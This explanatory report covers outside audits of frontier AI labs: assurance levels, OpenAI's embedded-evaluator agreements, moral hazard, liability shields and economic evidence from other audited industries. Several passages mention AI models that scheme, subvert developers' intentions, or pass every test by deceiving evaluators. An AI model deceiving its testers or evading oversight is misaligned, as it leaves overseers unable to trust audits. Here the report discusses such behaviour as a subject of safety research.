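# Do AI audits let labs neglect their own safety work, and who should be liable when an audited system causes harm?

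## What is an AI audit, and why might it make a lab less careful?

In an AI audit, an outside body examines a company that builds AI systems and reports a conclusion on which other people may rely. This report concerns the few companies that develop the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are known in the field as labs and in legislation as "frontier developers". Customers, insurers and regulators cannot see most of the information relevant to the safety of a lab's models, such as how the lab trained them, what its own tests found and who approved the release. An auditor examines some of this confidential information for them, much as an accountant examines a company's books for its shareholders. Labs have mostly accepted outside scrutiny voluntarily, but Illinois has now enacted an audit law, SB 315, which MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and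 Governance* (2026) describes.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of an AI audit. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. The paper defines "frontier AI auditing" as an outside party verifying a lab's claims about safety and security, and evaluating the lab's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verifying means checking whether a specific statement is true, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluating means measuring or characterising something, whether or not the lab has made any claim about it. The paper calls for both because a lab could pass verification alone by claiming almost nothing. Its example is a lab that states only that it thought about safety before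 release.

### What auditors examine, and who pays them

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), by an organisation that tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, sorts audits into five kinds according to their object:

- the AI system itself, meaning its behaviour and its internal workings;
- the design of the training run, including the data;
- the plan for deployment, meaning who gets access and which tools the system can use;
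- security against theft and misuse;
- governance, meaning how the institution makes and checks its decisions.

Brundage and colleagues add computing hardware to the list and argue that an auditor should judge the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A lab runs many models, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and a clean result on the flagship model doesn't cover the others. The lab may also relax a filter or connect a new tool a week after the auditor leaves. And even good safeguards on the public product give little protection if a thief can copy the model's weights (its learned numbers) from a badly guarded server.

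At the end of 2025, the same authors estimated that only a few hundred people were dedicated to this work, spread across small specialist organizations such as METR and Apollo Research and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Some labs also have an internal audit unit that checks the lab's risk management and reports to its board, but Brundage and colleagues do not count such a unit as independent.

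AI auditors get their money partly from philanthropy and partly from the labs. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates its assessors with funding or subsidised computing time and says that payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. That rule removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an assessor may still hope for the next contract or early access to the next model. Apollo Research, itself an auditor, acknowledged that an auditor with only a handful of possible customers has a reason to please them. It wanted regulators, rather than labs, to choose the auditor.

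### Tests for a lab, and audits

Most outside work so far has consisted of tests that a lab arranges on a particular model. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of its post. Outsiders therefore see only an account that OpenAI has cleared, though this doesn't make METR's measurements wrong.

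OpenAI makes modest claims for outside tests. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it wrote that outside testers "add an additional layer of validation for key risks". Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about safety. A test also doesn't always end in a verdict, so the fact that a model was tested doesn't show that the tester approved it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 among Apollo's past engagements, but Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of it.

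Some work is closer to an audit. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists reviews of developers' own risk assessments separately from evaluations of models. In these reviews, METR checks the lab's reasoning as well as the model's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level of their scale, although they write that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist.

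### Four levels of assurance

That scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level indicates how much confidence an outsider can place in an auditor's conclusion, given the auditor's time, access and methods.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What can escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that only skilled probing reveals; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
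| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of model internals, decision records, interviews across the staff | Negligence and sloppiness; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
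| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that the designers of the checks do not know | Several million dollars a year |

The authors report "very high uncertainty" about the costs. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. In January 2026, they thought labs could reach AAL-1 immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon.

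An audit's assurance level limits what anyone may infer from its result. In the paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion, an auditor finds no evidence, after a three-week evaluation, that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An insurer can rely on that finding for the system tested and the methods used, but can't infer from it that the lab guards its weights well or that the next version will behave the same way.

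Another weakness of AAL-1, the recommended minimum, is that the auditor largely takes the lab's statements at face value. If the lab cuts its own testing because it expects an audit, it also leaves the auditor with less evidence. The authors say negligence and sloppiness become detectable only at AAL-2, so an AAL-1 audit could miss the neglect it had encouraged.

OpenAI's most ambitious arrangement so far is hard to place on the scale. On 16 November 2026 the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. The length of the engagement and the access to training data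 resemble AAL-2, but the access to people is more limited. OpenAI approves in advance the employees with whom Apollo may speak freely, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages, as critics complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Continuous access to internal messages about safety belongs to AAL-3, so on that point the critics were asking for more than the near-term goal, but no more than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

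The more serious objection is that the lab can control what auditors examine and publish. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not truly independent when its subject has the final say over much of what investigators may examine. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Goodfire's work is less like an audit and closer to technical help for the lab, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers.

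### Less effort before an accident, less blame after it

In November 2023, Apollo Research made the case for AI audits but warned in the same document that labs may feel "licensed to neglect" their own safety work because they can rely on auditors to catch problems. After an accident, labs may also be able to use auditors as "legal shields" against liability. Apollo called this a plausible outcome and offered no evidence that it had happened. It proposed remedies for several other dangers on its list, such as licensing auditors or withholding details of the tests from the lab. For this one, it wrote only that the question of where responsibility and liability should fall would "require more consideration".

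The post also contains the opposite prediction, that a lab might become more cautious if it expects an audit and expects to lose money or reputation by failing it. Brundage and colleagues also think the prospect of independent review may lead a lab to invest in safeguards earlier. They add that auditing complements internal safety work rather than replacing it, but that describes how labs ought to use audits, and a lab under commercial pressure may use them as a substitute. Both predictions could be right, because a lab may become more careful when it faces a thorough audit with penalties and less careful when the audit is shallow and has none.

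Economists call the behaviour that Apollo feared moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss from a failure or is expected to prevent it. A cyclist who has insured a bicycle against theft may stop using a second lock. Even without insurance, the cyclist may leave it off where a guard watches the rack. A lab that counts on an auditor to find its mistakes is like the cyclist who relies on the guard. If the lab also expects the audit to spare it from paying damages, it has something like insurance as well.

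Apollo's claims about neglect and shields are therefore separate, and either can be true without the other. Suppose a lab halves its internal testing after hiring an auditor, a model then causes harm, and the court gives the audit no weight. The audit has led the lab to do less testing but hasn't protected it from liability. Now suppose a lab keeps up all its safety work, has an accident anyway, and escapes a claim because a statute protects audited companies. The victims go without compensation even though the lab did not cut back its safety work. The two problems can also be linked, since a lab that expects legal protection has less to lose from carelessness. But evidence of neglect comes from what labs do, while evidence of a shield comes from what courts and legislatures do, and a rule that fixes one problem may not fix the other.

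A third problem, which Apollo listed separately, is false public confidence. An auditor may overestimate what its tests can show, or a lab may knowingly use a weak audit to appear safe. Customers or officials may then trust the audit too much, even if the lab knows exactly how little the auditor checked, works hard on safety and remains fully liable. Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem, because the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise far less.

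### The legal terms

Most of the argument about blame concerns negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone who was owed that care. A lab could offer a good audit as evidence that it took reasonable care, and Brundage and colleagues expect that favourable findings could help clear a company that had behaved responsibly. The audit here is one piece of evidence, which the other side can challenge.

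Legislators can give an audit more force than that. A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions, such as passing an audit of a given standard. An immunity bars a claim even if the defendant was at fault, apart from listed exceptions. Either could protect the lab, but some proposals would protect the auditor instead.

When a lab and an auditor are both at fault, courts also need a rule for dividing the loss. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the full amount from either one, and whichever pays can then seek the other's share. Under several liability, each pays only its own share, and victims bear whatever they cannot collect. Suppose a court finds a lab 70% responsible for a $100 million loss and an auditor, which has only $5 million, 30% responsible. Under joint and several liability, the victims can recover the full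 $100 million from the lab, which then has little hope of recovering the auditor's $30 million share. Under several liability, they receive $70 million from the lab and $5 million from the auditor, leaving them $25 million short. Auditors of AI labs typically have far less capital than the companies they examine, so they could easily be what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court awards.

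## When would an outside audit reduce a lab's own effort?

A lab's response to an audit depends largely on two costs: what the lab pays if the auditor finds a flaw in its AI system, and what it expects to pay if everyone misses the flaw and it hurts somebody. If the first cost is much lower than the second, an audit lowers the expected cost of carelessness, and a lab that watches its costs will do less safety work of its own. A small model shows when this happens, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of any real company's costs.

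### A model of the lab's choice

Suppose that a lab spends x million dollars on finding and removing dangerous flaws before it releases an AI system. After this work, a dangerous flaw remains with probability

p = exp(−x/50).

If the lab spends nothing on safety, a flaw is certain, and each $35 million or so it spends halves the chance. An auditor then examines the system and finds the flaw, if there is one, with probability d. If the auditor finds it, the lab pays K, which covers the repair, the delay to the release and any penalty. A missed flaw causes harm H to other people. The lab expects to pay only a fraction s of that harm, because some victims won't sue, some will lose, and the damages may exceed what the lab owns.

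On average, then, a flaw that survives the lab's own work costs the lab

W = (1 − d)sH + dK.

The lab chooses x to minimize its total expected cost, x + pW. It stops spending when another dollar of safety work lowers pW by only a dollar, which happens at p = 50/W. The lab therefore spends more on safety when W is higher. The risk to the public depends on the chance that a flaw survives the lab's work and also escapes the auditor, which is p(1 − d).

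The table gives four cases in which an unfound flaw causes $1,000 million of harm and an auditor, if there is one, finds half of the remaining flaws.

| Case | K ($m) | s | Lab's safety spending ($m) | Chance that a flaw survives the lab's work | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | – | 0.3 | 89.6 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Audit | 100 | 0.3 | 69.3 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Same audit with a legal shield | 100 | 0.1 | 34.7 | 50% | 25% |
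| Audit with costly findings, no shield | 400 | 0.3 | 97.3 | 14.3% | 7.1% |

With the ordinary audit, the lab cuts its safety spending by about $20 million, because half of the flaws it leaves behind will now cost it $100 million each instead of an expected $300 million. This is the neglect that Apollo Research feared, but accidents still become rarer because the auditor catches more flaws than the lab's cutback adds. The total cost to society, made up of the lab's spending, the expected harm and the expected bill for fixes, also falls from $256 million to $207 million, before the auditor's fee. The auditor could do some of the work that the lab dropped for less money.

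The legal shield reverses the result. If passing the audit means the lab expects to pay only a tenth of the cost of any harm, it halves its spending again. An accident is then twice as likely as under the same audit without the shield, and 50% more likely than with no audit. In the fourth case, there is no shield and a finding costs the lab $400 million. The lab then spends more than it did with no audit, and the chance of an accident falls to 7.1%.

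### When effort rises and when safety falls

The formula for W can also be written as sH + d(K − sH). The audit therefore raises the lab's effort only if K is greater than sH, so a finding must cost the lab more than it would expect to pay for an accident. In the example, the threshold is $300 million. If K is below that, a better auditor reduces the lab's effort. If the auditor in the second case found 90% of the remaining flaws instead of half, the lab would cut its spending to $43.8 million, although the chance of an accident would drop to 4.2%.

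So the lab's effort is a poor measure of the public's safety. In this model, an audit never makes an accident more likely, as long as s stays the same and the lab knows how good the auditor is. At worst, the audit leaves the risk unchanged. That would happen if fixing a flaw cost the lab nothing, because the lab would then cut its spending until the chance of an accident was back at 16.7%.

That exact cancellation depends on how risk falls as spending rises. If the chance of a remaining flaw were 1/(1 + x/50), so that returns to safety work diminished faster, the lab would cancel only part of the audit's benefit. An audit with free fixes would then reduce the chance of an accident from 40.8% to 28.9%.

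A shield makes an audited lab more dangerous than an unaudited one if it saves the lab more on the flaws the auditor misses than the audit costs the lab on the flaws the auditor finds. With the numbers in the table, that happens if the shield cuts s from 0.3 to below 0.2. On the alternative curve, the shield has to be far stronger, cutting s to below 0.05. The curve for a real lab is unknown.

### How much depends on the assumptions

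In the model, the auditor finds half of the flaws the lab missed, as if their searches were independent. This assumption overstates how much an auditor would find. The flaws that survive a lab's own testing are usually the difficult ones, and an auditor who runs similar tests will tend to miss them too. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) divides linked failures into those where one failure causes another and those with a common outside cause. Audits are vulnerable to both. A lab that neglects its safety work leaves the auditor with less evidence, and a benchmark that fails to reveal a dangerous capability will fail for both the lab and the auditor.

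The reduction in effort matters most when the lab overestimates the auditor. Suppose the lab believes the auditor finds half of the remaining flaws, so it spends $69.3 million on its own safety work, but the auditor really finds one in ten. The chance of an accident is then 22.5%, which is higher than with no audit, even though the audit gives the lab no legal shield. With these numbers, a lab that holds this mistaken belief is more likely to have an accident than it would be with no audit whenever the auditor finds fewer than a third of the flaws.

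A lab can't easily find out what d is. Apollo Research wrote in 2023 that audits based on a system's behaviour could at best prove that a dangerous capability was present, not that it was absent. It also expected d to decline over time, since labs would train their systems, directly or indirectly, to pass the tests. Even without such training, the systems that pass every test may include those best at deceiving the tester.

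The assumption that the lab fixes what the auditor finds is more troublesome, because it conflicts with the condition for raising effort. An audit raises effort only if K exceeds sH, but in that case a lab that can ignore the auditor would rather release the flawed system and risk the lawsuits than pay for the fix. After a finding, the lab in the fourth case would release the system, because the fix would cost $400 million for certain and the release an expected $300 million later. The audit would then change neither the lab's effort nor the chance of an accident. In 2023, Apollo Research wrote that auditors could make only non-binding recommendations and that labs decided whether to act on them.

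There are several ways to resolve this conflict. A regulator could forbid the release. The auditor's warning could count against the lab in court, so that the lab would expect to pay more than 40% of the harm from a flaw it knew about. Or the $400 million could consist of a $100 million repair and a $300 million penalty that the lab owes as soon as the auditor finds the flaw, whatever it does next. The lab would then repair the flaw, since $100 million is less than $300 million, but it would still have the fourth case's incentive to avoid the finding.

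The model also leaves out reputation. If an accident would also cost the lab $200 million in business, the unaudited lab spends $115 million and the chance of an accident is 10%. The ordinary audit then reduces its spending to $89.6 million and the chance of an accident to 8.3%. A finding would have to cost the lab more than $500 million to raise its effort, although a failed audit that became public would damage the lab's reputation and so add to that cost, K. A favourable audit might also soften the public's anger after an accident, which would weaken the lab's incentive in the same way as a legal shield, without any change in the law.

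### Two parties and one loss

The model holds the auditor's diligence constant, but the auditor may also make less effort. The standard economic treatment of this problem is Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which studies people who produce a joint result. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) describes the problem as how to pay team members who can observe only the total output, not one another's effort. A member who works harder does all the extra work but receives only part of the benefit, so each member works too little.

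An outside audit can reduce a lab's own effort when the lab and the auditor share the cost of an accident. Suppose the lab would pay 70% of any loss and the auditor 30%, and that $10 million of extra testing by the lab would reduce the expected loss by $12 million. The testing is worth doing, but the lab doesn't do it because it would save only $8.4 million. The auditor has even less reason to look harder, because its share of the loss is smaller.

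Holmstrom's remedy is to have a third party administer payments that needn't add up to the team's actual loss or gain. If the lab and the auditor each had to pay the entire loss, with the surplus going to the state, testing would save the lab the full $12 million, so the lab would do it. Rasmusen (1987) notes in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that such contracts produce the best levels of effort when the members are indifferent to risk but not, in general, when they are risk-averse. A small audit firm facing a penalty that could ruin it is unlikely to be indifferent to risk. It might refuse the work or ignore any penalty beyond its assets.

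An auditor with enough access can also reduce the problem at its source by observing the lab's effort directly. An audit that searches the system for flaws partly replaces the lab's own search, while one that checks how much testing the lab did, and whether it acted on the results, makes it harder for the lab to cut back unnoticed. The second kind is more likely to complement the lab's safety work, provided that the lab faces consequences for a bad report.

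### Liability alongside regulation

Compulsory audits add a form of safety regulation to the lab's existing liability for harm, a combination economists have studied since the 1980s. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a company that can cause harm h chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where p(x) is the chance of harm, q is the chance that anyone sues, and y is the value of the company's assets. Liability is therefore weaker when victims may not sue or when the company's assets are worth less than the harm, and the fraction s in the model above combines these two weaknesses. In Shavell's numerical example with the weakest liability, a party with $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of facing suit would expect to pay $30,000 after causing $100,000 of harm, so its s is 0.3.

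Shavell assumes that each party knows how much harm it could cause, while the regulator knows only the range across all parties. Liability therefore leads more dangerous parties to take more care, but still too little, because they don't expect to pay in full. Regulation doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay, but the regulator must set the same standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safest parties and too lenient for the most dangerous ones.

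If both regulation and liability apply, each party takes the higher of two levels of care: what the standard requires or what the threat of a lawsuit makes worthwhile. In Shavell's example, the parties' potential harm is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. If regulation were the only tool, the best standard would require each party to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows what changes when liability also applies.

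| Assets and chance of suit | Better tool if society can use only one | Best standard alongside liability | Parties for whom the standard matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that would cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

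In the first two rows, the regulator can set a lower standard because fear of lawsuits leads most parties to exceed it. That benefit disappears if meeting the standard also gives a party immunity. Nobody would then have reason to spend more than the standard requires, and the most dangerous parties would cut back the most. Shavell observed that the law generally doesn't grant such immunity and that regulatory requirements seem to serve as minimums, which is the best arrangement in his model.

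In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, likewise argues that a liability shield replaces an AI lab's broad incentive to reduce risk by any cost-effective means with "a narrow incentive to do only what earns the shield". Whether legislators should offer labs a shield anyway is a separate question, which can be judged by looking at actual bills.

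The last row of the table complicates the case against shields. If liability is weak enough, no party does more than the standard requires, so removing liability does not reduce care. This could be true of the largest AI accidents. Weil points out that the worst harms AI might cause greatly exceed what AI companies would be worth in liquidation, and that "judgments above that value deter nothing". Safety against a catastrophe on that scale would depend mainly on how strict the audit was. Liability still encourages care for harms that a lab could afford to pay for, so a shield would do more damage there.

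Regulators may know things that the companies don't. Shavell extends the model to include a component of risk that all parties share but only the regulator can observe. In the example with the strongest liability, the best standard rises from $70 to $81 if this common risk is $10,000 higher than the parties think, and falls to zero if it is $10,000 lower. An auditor that works with several labs might have a similar advantage over any one of them, because it could have seen a failure at one lab that the others have yet to encounter.

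Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen reached a similar conclusion from a different weakness of liability in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987; a version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 1990). In their model, victims always sue and companies can always pay, but liability still fails because a company can't be sure how much care a court will demand. Under a negligence rule, the company pays for an accident only if it took less care than the court required. More care therefore helps it in two ways, by making an accident less likely and by improving its chance of winning in court if one happens.

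A company with a fairly precise idea of the court's standard takes more care than society would want, because a little extra care greatly improves its chance of winning. If the standard is very vague, the company takes too little care, because a little extra makes hardly any difference in court and the company expects to escape some claims altogether. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty, and car accidents as an example of low uncertainty. Frontier AI is probably closer to genetic engineering, since courts have decided few cases about how much testing a lab owes to strangers.

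A minimum safety standard corrects this kind of neglect. In the model, a company that learns of the minimum concludes that no court will accept less, so it raises its estimate of the court's standard and takes more care. The best minimum is lower than the level of care society wants, because uncertainty about the court leads the company to exceed the minimum. For a company that was already too careful, the minimum only adds waste.

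Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needs one more mild premise. For audits, a greater worry is how the company interprets the minimum. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the company takes it as a lower bound on the court's standard, and they acknowledge that their later results depend on what they assume about the company's revised beliefs. They also note that no court at the time accepted compliance with an agency's standard as a complete defence. A lab that believed a favourable audit would settle the question of negligence would do only what the audit required.

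### Backups that make people less careful

Engineers often add a second safeguard in case the first one fails. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that this can backfire when the safeguards are people. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities, and he described three ways in which extra guards could make a site less secure. The cognitive scientist Don Norman illustrates all three in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

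In a common-mode error, one event defeats all the safeguards at once. Norman's example is a DC-10 airliner whose backup hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage, so a single accident destroyed them all. Shirking means each person checks less thoroughly because others are checking too. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Overcompensation means taking greater risks because the system seems safer. Norman describes machine operators who run past a first limit because they trust a second detector to stop them.

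A lab that tests less because an auditor will test later is shirking. A lab that overcompensates might instead keep its testing budget the same and release more powerful systems, or release them faster. The small model leaves this out because it covers only one release. In its second case, the audit reduces the expected harm of one release from $167 million to $125 million. A lab that felt safe enough to release two such systems instead of one would raise the total expected harm to $250 million.

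*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode errors could make the system less secure as it grew, and shirking reduced its efficiency and worsened those errors. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire, but a simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, so this is no evidence that real organisations resist the temptation to overcompensate.

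Sagan's own figures for shirking are equally sensitive to assumptions, as his fellow nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn showed in a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). According to Bunn, Sagan's model starts with a single guard who is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards together achieve nothing. Bunn instead had each additional guard lower the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. If the guards succeed or fail independently, five guards are then about 92% effective together, compared with 56% in Sagan's version, and the total never falls to zero.

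Even in Sagan's harsher version, adding one auditor to one lab helps. It is like going from one guard to two, which raises their combined effectiveness from 75% to 84% even though each guard becomes less careful. A third guard doesn't raise it further, and a fourth lowers it. Sagan's warning therefore applies more strongly to a system checked by an internal safety team, several outside evaluators, a government institute and an auditor, each aware of all the others.

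Bunn also gave a reason why people might work harder when they have support. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack, because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if there were more of them. Similarly, lab employees who object to a release might argue harder if they expected an outside auditor to agree with them.

Bunn concluded that no one could tell from first principles alone which of these curves was right. He recommended measuring it in the mock attacks that American nuclear plants already had to undergo. An equivalent exercise for AI would be to plant known flaws in a system and estimate d from how many the auditor finds. Learning how the lab responds is harder, because someone would have to compare its safety work before and after the auditor arrived.

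## Is there evidence that outside checks displace internal safety work?

The best studies of outside checks come from polluting factories and dangerous workplaces, but they mostly measured things other than displacement, such as whether auditors told the truth or how many workers got hurt. They give good evidence that outside checks can reduce harm, but they don't rule out neglect because, as in the model above, harm can fall while a company does less safety work of its own. Measuring displacement directly would require records of a company's own safety work before and after outside checks began, and the same records for similar companies that nobody checked.

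### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A 1996 court order in the Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Plants hire and pay their own auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years at a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

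Plants in the reformed group could no longer choose their auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid it a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

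The regulator considered the usual audits useless for enforcement, and the repeat measurements support that view. Auditors reported that 93% of plants outside the reform were within the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed 59% of them above it. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported. These plants said they paid 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that properly auditing a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. The table covers all the pollutants, with percentages calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

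| | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeat measurement | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Excess in the auditor's figure | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Better auditors don't seem to explain this. In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and comparisons within firms showed the same pattern, although one of these estimates was too imprecise to rule out chance. The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Auditors reported much more pollution once they were paid for accuracy, but that pay wasn't assigned at random, so this is weaker evidence of its effect.

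The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. Capping the top 1% of readings shrank the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

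The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed because the dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when pollution was over ten times the limit. Plants appear to have responded to the penalty they expected, and those that expected only a letter changed little.

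Duflo and colleagues measured the auditors' honesty and the final pollution directly, but only inferred the plants' own effort. Plants must have done something to pollute less, but the study's estimate of what this cost them covers only equipment, not staff time or running costs.

The result is encouraging for honest auditing, but it is a weak test of displacement. Every plant in the sample already had to be audited, so the trial compared good audits with bad ones and can't show what plants would have done without any. More importantly, the auditors only measured pollution, so plants still had to control it themselves. A lab, by contrast, can leave some of its safety work to an outside evaluator, because that work includes testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Plants also faced little penalty for unreported pollution, so honest reports backed by penalties gave them more reason to be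 careful. In the earlier model, this is the case where an audit raises effort.

### Workplace inspections in the United States

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in high-risk industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that weren't inspected. Relative to the uninspected firms, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

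The uncertainty is large. Judging by their midpoints, the published 95% confidence intervals appear to be in logarithms. If so, they correspond to a fall of 2% to 16% in injuries and 8% to 40% in their cost. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

The study was not as well controlled as a clinical trial, although Levine also compared it to one. According to a US Department of Labor review, the researchers didn't know the full list from which the regulator had drawn its random selection, so they had to find comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. The review rates the causal evidence as "moderate". The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement.

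The same researchers later studied a federal programme that selected workplaces for inspection by a true lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Selection for inspection reduced serious injuries, those that kept a worker off the job, by 3% over the year of inspection and the next three years. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. Inspectors reached about 80% of the selected workplaces, and the estimated reduction at those was 4%.

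The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%. Part of the difference may arise because inspectors visited 24% of the unselected workplaces within three years of the lottery, which narrows the gap between the groups. The 4% figure doesn't correct for this. The paper also calculates that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection would help most, which suggests that some employers respond to an inspection much more than others.

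These figures all measure the resulting harm, so they don't show whether an employer became more careful or only fixed what the inspector pointed out. Levine names both as possible explanations. If the benefit really lasted five years, the employer's habits may have changed, but a machine guard that an inspector ordered would also keep working for years. An employer could even have stopped looking for hazards between visits and still had fewer injuries, if the inspector found enough hazards.

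A deeper problem is that these studies could miss displacement that begins before an inspection. A company that relies on an outside check cuts back when it expects the check, which may be long before anyone arrives. In both studies, the comparison firms also knew that an inspector might come. Levine told Congress that his method did not measure how the threat of an inspection affected other workplaces. If every employer in California had put slightly less effort into safety because the state employed inspectors, the effect would have been present in both groups and the comparison would not have shown it.

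Employers in these studies also paid some of the cost of later injuries, through workers' compensation insurance, whether or not they had passed an inspection. Because passing gave them no legal protection, the findings don't show that labs would keep up their own safety work if an audit reduced what they paid after an accident.

### Internal controls and second inspectors

Accounting offers more relevant evidence because the law makes a company's own checks part of what the outside auditor examines. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of American accounting scandals, requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors and fraud in the accounts. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also report on these controls. As Duflo and colleagues note, the act created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit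 public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Congress did not require companies to rotate auditors, though three former heads of the securities regulator had supported this, and companies continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

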